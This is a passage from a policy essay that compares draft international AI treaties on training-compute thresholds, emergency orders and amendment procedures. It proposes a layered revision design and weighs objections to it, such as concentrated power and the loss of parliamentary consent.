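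The approved list does not apply below 10²² FLOP. The draft leaves groups of up to sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, unmonitored, and the commentary estimates that sixteen would take about a week to reach that level. If the monitored threshold fell to 10²¹ FLOP, the same chips would reach it in about 17 hours. To keep the one-week margin, the agreement would have to cut the unmonitored group to fewer than two chips, although its drafters expect that finding clusters of fewer than a hundred chips may become quite difficult. An emergency order could not make that cut, because it lasts thirty days and the agreement gives states 120 days to move their first clusters into declared facilities.

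It is also unclear whether the United States or China could veto an emergency cut on its first day. Under the text, such a cut can remain in effect for thirty days, but each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. In the commentary, the body's quick decisions are expected to survive that veto.

Under Miotti's draft, each government could ban the method at home immediately, since Article XI allows stricter national rules. The separate ban on human-level AI would also still apply. Begishev's ban covers systems "functionally equivalent" to autonomous weapons regardless of computation, so a cheap drone that used the new method to choose its own targets would already be illegal. Inspectors might then need to examine software that a soldier can load in minutes, while the annex still described facility inspections.

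All of this assumes that someone outside the laboratory knows about the method. If its inventors had kept it secret and stayed below 10²² FLOP, neither the book's treaty nor the US-China agreement would have required them to report the run. Miotti's draft might have exposed it, because it requires anyone developing a system above a second, lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP to show that they are following safeguards, which may include outside audits.

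### A layered set of clauses

Different parts of these treaties need different revision procedures. The next table sorts the contents of a hypothetical AI treaty by how often they need to change. The hypothetical treaty has sixty parties, a fifteen-seat council like the one in the book's treaty, and the same initial limits as that treaty.

| Layer | Who changes it | When the change takes effect | Who can stop it |
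|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes, voting rules, powers of each body | All parties, with none against, a year after the proposal | For everyone, once 45 parties have ratified | Any party |
| Definitions | Two thirds of the parties voting, including most of those with large stocks of AI chips | For everyone, after 90 days | A third of the votes, or half of the large chip owners |
| Lower technical limits | A majority of the council members voting | For everyone, after 30 days | Half the council members voting, or the parties in a special vote |
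| Higher technical limits | Twelve of the fifteen council members | For everyone, after 90 days | Four council members, or the parties in a special vote |
| Emergency cuts | The Director-General | At once, for up to 30 days | Half the council members voting |

Letting any party veto changes to the treaty's purposes is tolerable because the purposes rarely go out of date. Changes to the voting rules should also be subject to a veto, since a majority that could rewrite those rules could give itself any power it liked. The one-year wait before a vote gives parliaments time to instruct their governments.

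Definitions need their own layer of amendment rules because changing a definition can effectively raise or lower a limit even if the number stays the same. Miotti's treaty and the US-China agreement both ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but Miotti's treaty counts 32-bit operations, and developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. A company could therefore argue that most of its training doesn't count toward the limit. The US-China agreement prevents this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. A change like that is too important to leave to a technical committee, but waiting for sixty ratifications would take too long.

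The council could move the technical limits only within bounds fixed in the top layer. Suppose it may not set the main limit below 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of its starting value. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the council would reach that floor after about six years, or a little under four if they become 6 times as efficient. Going lower would then need every party's agreement, which would involve parliaments again but could also lead to deadlock just as the council ran out of room to lower the limit.

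After each council decision, the parties would have thirty days to object. If twenty objected, all sixty would vote by written ballot within another thirty days, and a majority of the votes cast could overturn the decision. A cut would stay in force in the meantime. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, objections held up the Novichok change for eight months. Requiring twenty objectors and holding the ballot quickly would make stalling harder and reduce what parties could gain from it.

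The yearly review would begin with a public report from a scientific panel on how fast algorithms were improving. The council would then have to vote on whether to lower each limit, even if nobody had proposed it. Without a required vote, members would have to start a dispute to keep the rule from weakening as algorithms improved.

Emergency orders would need tighter drafting than in the existing proposals. Each order would last at most thirty days and could only stop or restrict training, because states could not move equipment in that time. The Director-General could not renew an order on the same facts. The council would have to vote on the order before it expired, with no quorum requirement, so that members could not defeat it by staying away. Any power to pause a class of training runs would have the same thirty-day limit.

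In the case of the new training method, this design would let the Director-General cut the limit on the first day. The council would confirm or reject the cut within thirty days, and any ballot of the parties would be over by about day 90. But that timetable depends on national law. A company in Texas or Shenzhen obeys its own country's statutes, so an overnight order would not bind it if the legislature must first pass a bill. The treaty should therefore require each state, before joining, to pass a law that makes published limits binding at home. Some constitutions may not allow this, and those states would need a short, fixed period to act on each new limit.

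### Whether loosening should be harder than tightening

In the book's treaty, the Council can raise or lower the limit by a simple majority, but an exception for a single project, such as a medical system, needs two thirds. With all fifteen members voting, an exception takes ten votes and raising the limit takes eight. The drafters can hardly have intended that a government with nine votes would fail to get its exception but could raise the limit for everybody.

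The US-China agreement requires both governments to agree to any lasting change. Its commentary presents this as a strength, because neither government can relax the rules alone under short-term pressure. But either government can also block a reduction in the limit, and a fixed limit gets weaker every month as algorithms improve. Requiring the same consent to lower a limit as to raise it therefore favours loosening. A government can weaken the limit just by withholding consent, whereas keeping it as strict as before requires everyone to agree to repeated reductions.

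This is a good reason to make tightening easier than loosening. Setting the limit too high is also the worse mistake, at least for anyone who accepts the premise of these treaties, because someone may train a system that no later vote can undo, whereas a limit set too low for a year only delays useful research.

The danger is that eight members could impose a cut in a panic and four could then block its reversal indefinitely. A government that foresees this may refuse to join, or may vote against every cut. So a simple majority should be able to undo a cut within its first year, while raising the limit above its earlier level would still need twelve votes. The council would also need a rule for proposals that tighten one limit and loosen another. Voting on each limit separately is safest, though it makes bargaining harder.

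A drafter could go further and have the limit fall automatically each year, for example to a third of its previous level, unless twelve members voted to stop it. Deadlock would then weaken the rule more slowly, but the size of the cut would be a guess. If algorithms became 6 times more efficient each year, the limit would still become twice as loose each year. If research restrictions held the yearly gain to 1.2 times, the limit would needlessly become two and a half times stricter each year.

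### Objections to the design

The design gives a few officials great power. One person could stop projects worth billions of dollars overnight, and eight governments could keep them stopped. The officials might be wrong, or a government might supply alarming evidence about a rival's laboratory for commercial reasons. Even the US-China agreement's drafters worry about "overzealous actors" who impose misguided restrictions. Fixed bounds, published reasons and a quick vote reduce this danger but don't remove it.

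The strength of the objection depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the next training run might be. Someone who sees a real chance of catastrophe will accept the risk of a mistaken thirty-day halt, but a government that thinks the danger remote will object to an unelected official having the power to halt work in its technology industry. A revision clause can't settle that disagreement, and states that haven't settled it probably shouldn't sign a treaty with this kind of emergency power.

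Other governments have good reason to resist control by two states. Under the US-China agreement, any training run above 10²² FLOP in any member country needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A Brazilian hospital would need both foreign powers' consent to train a medium-sized model, unless the technical body had granted an exemption. The two powers could also agree to raise the limit when it suited them both, and no one else could object. Their rivalry offers some protection against this, but not when they want the same thing.

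The fifteen-seat council has the opposite weakness, because the United States or China may never join a treaty in which others can outvote it on its most valuable technology. One compromise would let the two countries block a cut to the limit only when both opposed it. Either could then lose a vote if the other sided with the majority, which is the outcome each would fear most. If each insisted on its own veto, a drafter could still keep the other parties' right to object to raising the limit, which would at least stop the two countries from loosening the rules together.

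Loss of parliamentary consent is the hardest objection to answer. Supporters can say that a parliament approves the bounds when it ratifies, as it does when it lets a ministry set safety standards. Unlike a ministry, however, an international council does not answer to that parliament. The usual last resort is to leave, as the United States would have to do if the Senate rejected an adopted amendment to the IAEA's statute. Leaving is a much weaker safeguard in the US-China agreement, because a withdrawing state must give up or disable its large AI chip clusters.

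A treaty with such severe exit terms should therefore give parliaments more control while their countries remain in it. For example, the council's powers could expire after six years unless 45 parties renewed them through their own legislatures. If the powers expired, the limits would remain, but only the full conference could change them. Opponents would then have a fixed date to aim for, and limits that nobody could adjust quickly would soon start to weaken again. But parliaments may be more willing to grant powers they know they can take back.
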